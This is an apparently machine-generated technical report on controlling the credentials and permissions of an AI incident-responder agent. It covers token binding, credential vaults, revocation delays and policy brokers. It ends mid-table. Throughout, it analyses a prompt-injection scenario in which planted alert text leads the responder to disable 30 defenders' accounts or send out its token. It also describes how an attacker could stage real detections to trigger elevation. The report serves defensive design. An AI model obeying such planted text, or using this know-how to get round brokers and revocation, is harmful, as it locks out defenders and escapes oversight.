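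A thief who copies a proof together with its token may be able to reuse both at the same address. Fett and colleagues therefore require services to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. A service can also reject any proof whose unique number it has already seen, although this is difficult when several servers share an address but keep separate records. Mutual TLS avoids the problem because each signature covers values generated for one connection, so a recorded signature won't work on another.

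### Which platforms support binding

Binding works only if the identity provider issues bound tokens and the receiving service checks them. A responder that calls an identity platform, an endpoint platform and a log-analysis platform needs support from all three. Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)* describes its feature for applications, which follows RFC 8705. Microsoft's separate feature for people, Token Protection, has been available on more platforms since August (Entra Diff, *Token Protection*, 2026). Auth0, an identity service that companies build into their own applications, also offers certificate-bound tokens (Auth0, *Token Binding*).

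| Feature | What it binds | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Entra token binding | Access tokens of applications | Private preview |
| Entra Token Protection, native apps | Sign-in tokens of people on registered devices | General, on Windows, macOS, iOS and iPadOS |
| Entra Token Protection, browser apps | Sign-in tokens of people on registered devices | Preview on Windows and macOS, for Azure Resource Manager only |
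| Auth0 token binding | Access tokens of applications | Part of its Highly Regulated Identity offering |

Most organisations can't yet rely on Entra's binding for a responder because it is in private preview, available only to customers Microsoft chooses. Microsoft lists the feature under custom APIs, which customers write themselves, and not under Microsoft Graph, which a responder would use to disable accounts. A change to Microsoft's library documentation on GitHub also describes binding for managed identities, but only as an internal preview.

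Customers who write their own services also have to check the binding correctly. Microsoft's sample code compares the two hashes only if the caller presents a certificate. Unless the server refuses connections without one, a thief could avoid the comparison by not presenting a certificate.

Token Protection is more mature but wouldn't help an unattended responder. When someone registers a device, Entra issues a long-lived sign-in token and binds it to that device. An organisation can then require bound sign-in tokens for services such as Exchange Online and Teams. Microsoft says the protection covers only the user who signed in to the device, so it wouldn't cover a responder running under a service principal. Even for people, it protects the tokens used to obtain access tokens, but the access tokens themselves can still be bearer tokens. Security analysts are also less protected because Microsoft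 lists the Microsoft 365 Security and Compliance Center among the web applications that Token Protection doesn't support.

Where binding isn't available, Microsoft recommends restricting the networks from which people and programs can sign in. An organisation can apply such a policy to a responder it built itself, if it pays for an additional licence. It can't apply one to a vendor's application that serves many customers, according to Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026). The policy is also weaker than binding, because Entra usually checks it only when issuing a token. It would stop a thief outside the allowed networks from using the responder's secret to get a new token, but usually not from using an already copied access token.

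### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent can't reveal a credential that it never receives. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies of a key may remain after someone pastes it into a prompt: the conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages. Kenney and colleagues describe and test a vault that stores credentials and makes authenticated calls for the agent. They all work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in their own account.

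For each outside service, the vault keeps a record called a connector, which contains the service's address, the secret and where in the request the secret goes. The agent's code gets only the connector's identifier. When the code calls the service, a component the code can't access adds the secret, but only if the request is going to the address on record. The gateway in Okta's demonstration similarly used a certificate that the agent couldn't read.

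On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments with one connector each. They set the expected security result for each of 16 checks beforehand, and all 16 came out as expected. A call to GitHub succeeded although the agent's code supplied no credential. The researchers found no secrets in the 20 environment variables or in 12 files where programs often keep credentials. The secret didn't appear in the responses from three websites that send back whatever request they receive, and a call to OpenAI failed for lack of a credential, as it should. Two addresses where cloud software can obtain credentials didn't respond.

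One of the two connectors failed because it was set to send its key in a header. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis requires the key for its economic data in the web address, so the service rejected the call. No secret leaked, but a responder with the same fault would be unable to contain an intruder, even though its key would be safe from theft.

Sixteen hand-picked checks can show that the vault works under ordinary conditions, but not how often it would fail under attack. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens if a service redirects a request to another address, or if an attacker controls the service. Nor did they verify the vault's encryption, audit logs or separation between customers. A vault also gathers many secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed in 2024 that it had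 detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for applications it hosts.

They also scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. In their judgement, the vault reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection falls only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. They didn't run a prompt-injection benchmark, which they say would be the most valuable extension of their work. The 12 is therefore an untested estimate, and they have an interest in a low score.

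### A token copied from a log

A thief who finds the responder's bearer token in a server log while it is still valid can start disabling accounts immediately. Certificate-bound tokens prevent this because the service rejects them unless the sender has the matching private key, which the thief doesn't have.

A DPoP-bound token stolen from a log is useless without a valid proof. If the log also recorded the proof, the thief could reuse both to send requests with the same HTTP method and URL until the proof expired, unless the service rejected proof IDs it had already seen. The danger is greatest when the thief can read the log as it is written, because a proof in a week-old log would have expired.

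A vault keeps the token out of the agent's prompts and memory, and out of any log that records them. The token could still appear in the logs of the vault or of the receiving service, and anyone who copies a bearer token from there can use it. Kenney and colleagues' score for leaks through logs and error messages falls only from 16 to 8. The vault and binding therefore work well together, because the vault reduces the number of places where a token can leak and binding makes a leaked token useless.

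### Malware on the responder's machine

Malware that can read the responder's files might copy the private key along with the token, and the attacker could then pass every check from his own computer. Microsoft therefore recommends keeping the key in hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that signs data without releasing the key.

But the chip doesn't stop the malware from requesting signatures. With mutual TLS, the malware can open connections from the responder's machine and relay the attacker's calls through them. With DPoP, it can use the responder's key to sign proofs and send them to the attacker for use on another machine. It can also prepare proofs dated in the future, which Fett and colleagues compare to a bank employee creating proofs on a work computer and taking them home.

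A service can prevent attackers from stockpiling proofs by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. Even without this value, proofs prepared in advance stop working when the token expires, because each one contains the token's hash.

Malware in the agent's environment can use a credential without stealing it from the vault. It can call the connector by its identifier, as the agent does, and the vault will add the credential. If the malware reaches the vault's machine, the attacker may get the stored secrets too.

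With a hardware key or an intact vault, as with a managed identity, an attacker generally loses access when the defenders remove his malware. The attack in the running example takes only half a minute, so they may remove it too late to stop the attack.

### A responder told to disable accounts

When planted text misleads the responder in the running example, nobody has stolen anything. To disable the security team's accounts, the responder connects to the identity platform with its own certificate and signs with its own key. The hash in the token matches the certificate, the token hasn't expired, and the responder has permission to disable accounts, so the platform carries out each call.

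DPoP wouldn't stop an attacker who misleads the responder, because the responder's software signs the proof after the model has chosen the account. A vault wouldn't stop the attack either, because the request goes to the right address through a connector that the agent is allowed to use. The checks establish who is calling, and they pass because the caller is the rightful holder of the key. A longer key or better hardware would make no difference. To refuse the call, the platform would need a permission limited to a particular action as well as a particular key. Kenney and colleagues accept that their vault has the same limit, and recommend granting fewer permissions and checking each action outside the model.

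Binding makes the attack easier to investigate. The platform's log shows the responder's identity when a bearer token is used, but investigators can't tell from the token whether the responder or a thief sent it. With a certificate-bound token, they know that the caller could use the responder's private key. If the key is in hardware, they can concentrate on the responder and its machine, starting with what the responder read just before the first account was disabled. They still won't know who planted the text. If several agents share one key, a compromised agent might have been able to act as another.

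Binding also prevents an attacker who can manipulate the responder from using its token himself. Instead of planting text to make the responder disable accounts, he could plant text to make it send its token to an outside address. If the responder can read and send a bearer token, the attacker can then make the calls himself, and a limit of three accounts an hour in the responder's own software wouldn't apply to him. If the token is bound to a key that the responder can't reveal, he has to keep working through the responder, where the limit still applies.

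## How fast access can be withdrawn

When the responder in the running example starts disabling the security team's accounts, its token is valid, its key is its own, and its role may have hours left to run. Somebody has to take its access away. The number of accounts it disables in the meantime depends on how long four stages take:

1. **Detection:** a person or a monitoring rule notices that something is wrong.
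2. **Decision:** somebody with the right to do so chooses to withdraw the access.
3. **Propagation:** the decision reaches every service that accepts the responder's calls.
4. **Enforcement:** each of those services refuses the next call.

The revocation delay covers only propagation and enforcement. If the responder makes v calls a second, the total number of calls is:

v × (detection + decision + revocation delay)

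Suppose the organisation needs five minutes to notice the attack and another five to decide what to do, which is fairly fast for the middle of the night. At one call a second, the responder makes 600 calls before anyone acts. If its token then works for another 90 minutes, it can make 5,400 more. Cutting the revocation delay to five minutes reduces the 5,400 to 300 but does not affect the first 600, and the attack on the 30 accounts needed only 30 calls.

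The decision to switch off the responder can take a while for good reasons. Switching it off also stops it from containing real intruders, and the attacker who planted the alert is already inside the network. A manager who sees 30 accounts disabled at once can't immediately tell whether the responder has gone wrong or caught a real takeover.

### Why a disabled identity can keep working

Entra won't issue new tokens to a disabled identity. But services check Entra's tokens locally, and they can still accept one issued earlier because it contains everything they need. In an example from Insinuator, an administrator disables a user and revokes the user's refresh tokens, but an attacker who already has an access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes.

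Entra supports neither of the two main OAuth extensions that help end access before a token expires. The first, token introspection, lets a service check with the identity provider whether a token is still valid. According to Insinuator, Microsoft objects that an extra round trip for every call would add too much overhead. The second, token revocation, lets a client tell the provider to cancel a token. This wouldn't help by itself, because a service that checks tokens locally never queries the provider about them.

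AWS checks a role's current policies every time someone uses its temporary credentials. It can't recall the credentials, but an administrator can attach a policy that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time. AWS refuses those requests once the new policy has spread through its systems. The policy affects every session of that role, so other programs that share it must fetch new credentials. A thief who can still assume the role can fetch new ones too, unless the administrator also removes that right.

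### Continuous access evaluation for applications

Microsoft Entra shortens the delay with continuous access evaluation (CAE), which sends services notice of events that should end someone's access. Microsoft first tried shorter token lifetimes, but found they made applications less reliable "without eliminating risks". CAE is based on the OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an industry standard for messages instructing a service to stop honouring a valid token. A service can receive these messages as events happen or collect them at intervals.

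CAE began with people's sessions. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes the version for applications. Adapted from Microsoft's sequence for users, it would work like this for a responder:

1. The responder's software requests a token and declares that it can handle an early refusal. Its developers have to add this declaration, a claim named xms_cc with the value cp1.
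2. Entra issues a token that contains the same claim.
3. An administrator disables the responder's service principal, and Entra sends an event to Microsoft Graph.
4. The responder makes its next call. Graph checks the token, finds the event and refuses the call, although the token hasn't expired.
5. The refusal includes a claims challenge, which tells the software to discard its stored token and return to Entra. Entra refuses to issue another because the service principal is disabled.

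Three events can trigger revocation of a service principal's access tokens: an administrator disables the service principal, an administrator deletes it, or Microsoft Entra ID Protection finds that it is at high risk. Administrators can also set the risk level to high with Microsoft's *Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised* command. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* reports that a Microsoft post of 26 August 2026 covered this use under the title "Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE". Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a summary of the updated guidance, describes revocation within minutes rather than instantly, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes.

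Marking the responder as high-risk may achieve little by itself. The claims challenge sends it back to Entra, which would presumably issue a new token unless a Conditional Access policy blocks risky applications. Collab365 Spaces notes that such a policy needs its own licence. Disabling the service principal avoids this problem.

CAE for applications works only for calls to Microsoft Graph. The responder in the running example disables accounts through Graph, so CAE could stop those calls. But the responder might isolate machines through another company's endpoint platform, and Insinuator found no public interface that would let other companies' services join CAE. The responder's token for that platform would therefore keep working until it expired or somebody revoked it there.

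CAE also doesn't support managed identities, so an organisation that follows Microsoft's advice to use one gets tokens that it can neither shorten nor recall through CAE. Microsoft limits CAE to line-of-business applications, which Collab365 Spaces describes as single-tenant (serving one organisation), so it apparently doesn't cover a vendor's responder that serves many customers. Microsoft's page doesn't mention agent identities.

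A client gets a CAE token only if it requests one, so a thief with the responder's root credential could request an ordinary token instead. This might not protect the thief. Insinuator cites earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which Graph sometimes also rejected ordinary tokens after an administrator had disabled or deleted the user's account.

### How long revocation took in tests

In *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the security firm ERNW measured the delay for users. It triggered each documented event three times for each of four services, then repeated a request every ten seconds until the service refused it.

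| Service or event | Time until refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
| Microsoft Graph | About 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Exchange Online | Often about 5 minutes |
| High user risk | Often 2 to 5 minutes, even on the faster services |
| Call from a forbidden network location | Immediate in every test |

High-risk events took longer because Entra had to calculate a risk score before sending anything. All of these times are within the 15 minutes that Microsoft says an event may take to spread. Three measurements per combination are too few to establish a typical delay, and Insinuator presents them only as a rough indication. The measurements also used users' tokens, so the range for Graph is only a reasonable guess for an application. If that range applies to applications, the responder could disable between ten and 300 more accounts after an administrator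 disabled its service principal.

The network location check is the most useful one against a credential thief. Entra usually applies location policies only when it issues a token, but with CAE the service also applies them to calls. Microsoft supports this for applications that call Graph. Graph should then reject the responder's CAE token if a thief uses it from their own network, even if nobody has noticed the theft. The policy wouldn't stop a manipulated responder, which calls from its usual address.

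michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an older test that deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, a web tool for trying out calls to Graph. The tool's token kept working for up to 24 hours after Entra had issued it. The token belonged to a signed-in person, so the rules for applications that act alone may not have applied, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. Still, an organisation whose responder acts on behalf of an analyst should revoke the analyst's sessions as well as deleting the application.

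### Tokens that last 28 hours

Tokens in a CAE session can be revoked early, so Microsoft lets them last much longer, up to 28 hours. It says this makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture" because events now end access when necessary, so expiry matters less.

That holds if every relevant event reaches every relevant service. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) calls the position reasonable in principle but points out that many applications and clients don't use CAE. In ERNW's tests, only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check supported CAE, and only seven of those 33 issued tokens with the long lifetime. An organisation can also shorten users' token lifetimes back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency, a Conditional Access rule about how often people must log in again.

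The exchange is worthwhile mainly if someone notices a theft. Suppose a thief copies a new CAE token, the organisation responds after 20 minutes, and the service enforces the revocation five minutes later. The thief has access for 25 minutes, compared with up to 90 with an ordinary token. If nobody notices, the ordinary token expires after 90 minutes, but the CAE token can last 28 hours. At one call a second, a thief could make 5,400 calls with the ordinary token and 100,800 with the CAE token.

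It is unclear whether the 28-hour figure applies to a responder. Microsoft gives it for CAE sessions in general, and its page on applications doesn't give a lifetime. The long-lived tokens in the tests by ERNW and michev.info all belonged to users, and michev.info failed to obtain a CAE token for an application acting alone. An organisation that opts its responder in can check the expiry time in one of the responder's tokens.

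If the tokens do last that long, they could defeat just-in-time elevation. Insinuator notes that removing a role isn't a documented CAE event and that its effect on existing tokens is unclear. A responder that fetched a token at the end of a five-minute elevation window might therefore keep the extra permission for more than a day. Configuring a ten-minute lifetime might not prevent this, since Microsoft says Entra ignores configured lifetimes for clients in CAE sessions.

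### Counting operations instead of minutes

A credential can also expire after a set number of operations. Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that this suits fast software better than an expiry time. He borrows the idea from computer processors, which keep local copies of data and must stop using them when the original changes. A token is similarly a copy of a permission, and revocation makes it outdated.

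Parakhin compares four ways to deal with outdated copies. The table shows the limit on unauthorised calls after revocation and the result of a simulation for each. In the simulation, one agent makes 100 calls per time step (tick), and the authority revokes its credential at the start.

| Method | Limit on calls after revocation | Simulated calls |
|---|---|---|
| The authority notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | Speed × network delay | 500 |
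| The agent checks its status at intervals, a delay of 24 ticks in all | Speed × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The credential expires after 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

To prove the limit for the last method, suppose a credential allows n operations and the agent has used k of them when the authority revokes it. The agent can perform the remaining n − k operations, but must then ask for a new credential, which the authority refuses. It can therefore perform at most n operations after revocation, regardless of its speed.

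The simulation adds little to the proof because the agent works at a constant speed, so the results reproduce the formulas. The 120-fold difference between the last two rows follows from the choice of 60 ticks and 50 operations. Parakhin's other two scenarios, each run ten times with different random choices, show how much such settings matter.

In one simulated scenario, ten slower agents work in a chain of delegation. A limit of 60 operations allowed 32.3 unauthorised calls on average, slightly more than the 29.9 with an expiry time. Immediate notification allowed the fewest, at 14.9. In the other scenario, a monitor revokes access after a sudden burst of activity. The operation limit allowed 16 unauthorised calls and the expiry time 2,950.8, but the credentials' lifetime was ten times as long as the simulation, so none could expire. Having the agent check its status every ten ticks allowed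 fewer calls than either, at 10.8.

In the running example, the slower responder would make one call a second after the decision to revoke, and the faster one would make ten.

| Arrangement | 1 call a second | 10 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| Token with 90 minutes left | 5,400 | 54,000 |
| Token with 5 minutes left | 300 | 3,000 |
| CAE event enforced after 5 minutes | 300 | 3,000 |
| CAE event enforced after 10 seconds | 10 | 100 |
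| Credential limited to 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The responder's speed matters in every row except the last. An event that takes effect in ten seconds allows fewer calls than a 50-operation limit at one call a second, but more at ten calls a second. Parakhin recommends operation limits for agents that exceed about ten operations a second, so they aren't really meant for the slower responder.

The limit applies only after somebody has revoked the credential. During the ten minutes the organisation takes to notice and decide, the responder can replace its credential every 50 operations and make all 600 calls. Even a three-operation limit wouldn't protect the 30 accounts, because the responder would renew its credential after every three operations. A cap of three disabled accounts an hour, however, would block the fourth whether or not anyone had noticed the attack.

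Lower limits also require more exchanges with the authority. A limit of 50 operations adds one for every 50 calls, and a limit of ten adds one for every ten. In the simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations, but a thief using a copied credential would have no reason to do so. The service would have to keep the count instead, and if several servers accepted the credential, they would need to share the total. That would bring back some of the communication that local checking avoids. As Parakhin acknowledges, an attacker could also use the remaining operations for whatever does the most damage.

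### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

An administrator who withdraws access usually gets a message that the request succeeded. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, show how little that message may prove when an agent reaches its tools through several gateways, programs that check each call before passing it on. They divide revocation into six steps:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
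2. The issuer queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls and confirms this.
6. No further effects of the agent's calls occur during a set period of observation.

Liu and colleagues built a test system on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocations to two receivers, each of which passed them to four gateways. The researchers then blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

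That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery, but the revocations did not reach the receiver's four gateways. Of the 225 calls made after each revocation, 112 went to those gateways. They allowed all 112, and each call created a file or a database record. The result was the same in all 60 repetitions. When the connection worked, the gateways refused every call.

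About half the calls got through because of how the researchers divided the gateways, so that share doesn't measure how often such faults happen. The fault can occur even when a system uses a standard for delivering revocations, since Keycloak used the OpenID standard's messages and its delivery worked as intended. Polling wouldn't automatically repair the fault either, because the sender no longer treats a message as pending once a receiver has acknowledged it.

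Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent, based on gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks, revoking its access after its first tool call. With the gateways working, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, all refused. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, all allowed, and 145 changes to files or data. The agent completed few of its tasks, but such changes can do damage even when the task fails.

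An organisation can apply the same test to its own off switch. If the responder reaches the identity platform and the endpoint platform through separate gateways, each gateway should confirm that it has installed the block. Somebody should then watch for newly disabled accounts and newly isolated machines, because confirmation alone is weaker evidence. In eight cases that Liu and colleagues designed, only one revocation was complete, but a rule based on gateway confirmations would have accepted six as complete.

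### Delegated and queued work

A responder can also hand work to something that doesn't depend on its token. In the running example, it might put 30 requests to disable accounts into a playbook's queue. The playbook runs under the log-analysis platform's own identity, so it will still disable the accounts even if an administrator then disables the responder and every service enforces that decision.

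Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are inconclusive.

| What the administrator sees | What it shows | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a cancellation | The system running the task received the request | Work already under way, or handed to sub-agents, may finish |
| The agent's process ended | One program stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and queued messages may run |
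| The issuer revoked the token | That token no longer works, subject to any delay | Credentials derived from it, or jobs already accepted, may remain usable |

Zhu and Wang propose that each piece of work record which original grants of authority support it. When an administrator withdraws one grant, work that depends on it must stop, and shared work can continue only if another valid grant is enough to support it. Stopping everything the responder ever contacted would go too far, because it could shut down a playbook system that another team has instructed to contain a real intrusion.

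The protocol has three main parts. First, a central record retires the grant, so nobody can create new authority from it. Each service that could carry out an action then installs a fence, a rule that refuses further actions under the retired grant. Finally, the protocol accounts for every task and message already in transit between systems. Without this last part, two services could each correctly report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.

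The protocol reports the grant as inactive only if all the evidence is present, and as still active if it finds live work. If a service can't show what work it has pending, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn that into success. A sub-agent run by an outside company could easily cause this outcome.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 prepared cases, without any outside services. The system still carried out a scheduled action after a cancellation alone. It also did so when the grant had been retired in the central record but no fence was in place yet. Once the fence was in place, the system rejected the action, even after a restart. Real services would need software to install these fences and report their pending work, and the tests don't show how many services could do this.

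Access may be revoked after a service accepts a call but before the call finishes. The service has to either check the permission again immediately before the action or treat the action as having happened before the revocation.

### After the responder has stopped

Even an instant revocation would have to begin within half a minute to save any of the 30 accounts, and it can't begin until a person or a monitoring rule has noticed the attack. Automatic detection could help, but ERNW's high-risk events often took two to five minutes to take effect, and the responder would have finished by then.

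In the running example, CAE could help the attacker. Disabling a user is one of the events that CAE enforces for people, so defenders who use Teams might lose access within 10 to 40 seconds. If the responder uses a managed identity, CAE can't withdraw its token in the same way.

Revocation doesn't reverse anything the responder has done. The 30 accounts stay disabled until somebody with a working account enables them again. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as a separate job that needs its own authority. Parakhin points out that revocation also doesn't remove information an agent has already read.

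Microsoft says that if an administrator restores an account soon after disabling it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40. The defenders could therefore be without email for longer than the 29 minutes a criminal intruder takes, on average, to move to another machine.

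## Elevation decided outside the model

Withdrawing access comes too late in the running example, because the responder can disable the security team's 30 accounts in half a minute. Refusing the permission beforehand would prevent the attack, so it matters who decides whether to grant it. If the responder only has to request the permission, as with a Google Cloud grant that needs no approval, planted text can cause it to do so. A person can decide instead, but people are slow and get tired. A broker outside the model can also decide, like the one that enforces the budget in Parkinson and colleagues' proposal.

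### How a broker works

Surapani and colleagues argue that each proposed call should lead to its own decision about elevation. Before issuing any authority, the system checks who delegated the task, whether the operation falls within it, whether the details comply with policy, whether the permission is still current, and where the content behind the request came from. For the responder, this could work as follows:

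1. The responder proves its identity to the broker. This starting identity lets it read alerts and propose actions, but not disable accounts.
2. The model proposes one action in a fixed format, giving the operation, the account and the alert number.
3. The broker looks up the facts its policy needs. It takes them from the systems that recorded them and ignores the responder's explanation.
4. The broker applies the policy and then allows the action, refuses it or passes it to a person.
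5. If it allows the action, it either gives the responder a credential that covers only that action, or makes the call itself.
6. The broker records the proposal, the facts and the decision.

The first step solves what Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which an agent needs a credential before it can request one. They separate the starting identity from the authority to act, so the starting credential proves which program is making the request and permits little else. A thief who copies it can only submit proposals, and the broker checks them as it would the responder's.

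For Entra, the broker would probably have to make the API call itself, because an application can't request a token that works for only one account.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the decision with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes looking up the salary and then sending an email. The system denies both calls because the user delegated only the reading of a calendar and because the proposals came from untrusted content, so it doesn't have to recognise the invitation as an attack. The example comes from a literature review and was not run as an experiment.

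A responder is a harder case than a meeting summariser, which never needs salary data. Disabling accounts is part of a responder's ordinary work, so the broker has to decide whether this particular account should be disabled.

A check close to the model can take account of what the agent has read, but the agent may reach the service by another route. The agent can't avoid a check at the service, but the service usually receives only a valid credential and a request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places. In the running example, the broker would examine the alert, and the identity platform would refuse requests from the responder itself to disable accounts.

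### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They call a system well governed only if the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They derive eight requirements from this, several of them familiar, such as short-lived credentials and tokens bound to their holder. They consider it essential that infrastructure outside the model makes every access decision, because "if the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access."

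They then ran LangGraph, a common tool for building agents, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the eight requirements by default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because its authorisation rules are based on OAuth. It met the requirement for short-lived tokens and some others in part, although two of the paper's tables differ on which. The three frameworks aren't presented as access controls, so anyone who builds a responder with them has to add that control.

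Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It gives each agent a signed token that lists what the agent may do and works only for that agent. An agent can have the broker issue a narrower token to a helper agent, but never a broader one. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model.

The broker stopped all four kinds of attack the researchers had defined, including token theft and a compromised helper agent. It also stopped 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised helper could perform 1.5 actions on average. When the agents shared one broad token, the helper could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment.

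Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the 8,100 figure depends on how large they made the environment. The 1.5 figure is the size of the task given to the helper, so it shows that the broker enforced its grants. The tests used no live model and treated actions as abstract pairs of a tool and a resource. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

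The larger difficulty for a responder is who writes the grant, because authority in this design starts with a person and the responder works unattended. If somebody gives it a general grant to disable accounts, that grant covers the 30 defenders' accounts, and the broker will allow every call. Otherwise, something has to decide for each alert which accounts the responder may disable.

### Setting permissions from the task description

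A system could narrow the grant automatically by working out what a task needs before the agent reads any untrusted data. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests this idea on office work. Its system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no fixed rule forbids combining it with another permission. One such rule stops most departments from combining database access with web requests.

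The dataset has 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs. Noyan trained the classifier, a fairly small language model, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. It did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, so an organisation could probably run such a check on its own hardware.

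Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight each arrangement removed compared with giving the agent all 15 permissions. Role limits alone removed 27.9 per cent. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent, and adding the rules against combinations did not change it.

The difference shows how many more permissions a role can carry than a single task needs, but the score also rises when the system refuses too much. It counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. With role limits and the classifier, 23 per cent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided before the experiments that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed, and that its average precision, the share of granted permissions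 that tasks needed, should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would behave under attack. Noyan expects it to grant too much access if an attacker has poisoned the task description. Such poisoning may be uncommon in an office, where a colleague usually writes the description, but a responder's tasks come from alerts.

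If the responder's task description is always "investigate this alert and contain any threat", the classifier will predict the same permissions 200 times a day, which is close to standing access. Adding details of the alert lets the classifier distinguish a suspicious email from a stolen account, but the attacker may have written some of those details. Fixing the permissions in advance protects the responder only if the description contains nothing an attacker could have influenced.

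### Tying the credential to a signed action

A broker can also wait until the agent has read the evidence and proposed an exact action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) divides this work between two components. An admission layer examines the proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate that states the operation, the target, the details and any limits. The broker carries out only what the certificate describes, so a certificate to disable a clerk's account couldn't be used to disable an analyst's.

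In He and Yu's example, an agent requests permission to open one firewall port to a range of internal addresses. The broker verifies the certificate and confirms that it still applies. It also confirms that something can enforce each limit, and refuses the request otherwise. The broker obtains a temporary credential only after these checks, and its proxy uses the credential on the agent's behalf. AWS can restrict the credential to one group of firewall rules, but may not be able to restrict it to one port. If it can't, the proxy checks the port before forwarding the call.

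He and Yu tested a prototype on AWS and Kubernetes, with 5,000 trials for each arrangement. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. Their conclusion gives about 195 milliseconds for AWS, probably because the time to obtain a credential is 46.7 milliseconds in their tables but 105.2 in the text. Using the larger number brings the total to about 195.

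Either delay would be acceptable for a responder. At 195 milliseconds a call, the broker would add less than six seconds to disabling 30 accounts. Dantuluri and Sundi report 2.6 microseconds for a decision, but that covers only checking a token. Most of the delay in He and Yu's prototype comes from querying the target's current state and obtaining the credential.

He and Yu also submitted 1,000 cases each of nine kinds of invalid request, such as requests that didn't match their certificates. The broker refused all 9,000. Its checks were designed to catch these faults, so the result shows that the checks work, but not that the list of checks is complete.

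The evaluation leaves out the admission layer, which makes the difficult decision. He and Yu exclude its delay from their measurements and acknowledge that the broker will carry out a harmful action if the admission layer wrongly approves it. If the admission layer accepted the planted alert as genuine and signed 30 certificates, the broker would disable the defenders' accounts and log each action accurately.

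### Staging a real detection

The simplest policy for a broker is to elevate the responder whenever a high-severity alert arrives. This doesn't work if the responder's own model rates the severity, because the model is then in effect elevating itself, and planted text can change its rating. Surapani and colleagues warn more generally against policies that rely on facts supplied by the model they are supposed to control.

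If the broker instead uses a severity that the detection system assigns by fixed rules, the attacker can still trigger elevation. In the running example he is already inside the network, so he can run a well-known password-stealing tool on a machine he controls. The detection system correctly reports a severe threat. The broker confirms the alert is real and elevates the responder for five minutes. The alert also includes the command the attacker typed, in which he has planted text saying the 30 accounts are compromised. The responder then disables those accounts.

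None of the three studies tested a staged detection. Noyan's warning about poisoned descriptions comes closest, but an attacker who stages a detection can trigger the elevation without false text. He needs false text only to direct the responder at the right accounts.

The policy makes this easy because an alert about one machine gives the responder permission to disable any account. The broker could instead allow action only against the account or machine named in the detection. The attacker would then have to stage a detection for each of his 30 targets, which would be more work and more conspicuous, but not necessarily difficult. He could enter wrong passwords for each account until the detection system reported password guessing. He could get the defenders' laptops isolated by emailing the defenders a file that security products recognise as malware. The alerts would be real and would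 identify the laptops he wanted isolated, even though he had never controlled them.

### Which facts an attacker can produce

A broker is therefore only as reliable as the facts it checks, and the attacker may have arranged for those facts to be true. The table assumes that the attacker controls one employee's machine and account but has no administrative rights.

| Fact the broker might check | Can the attacker produce it? |
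|---|---|
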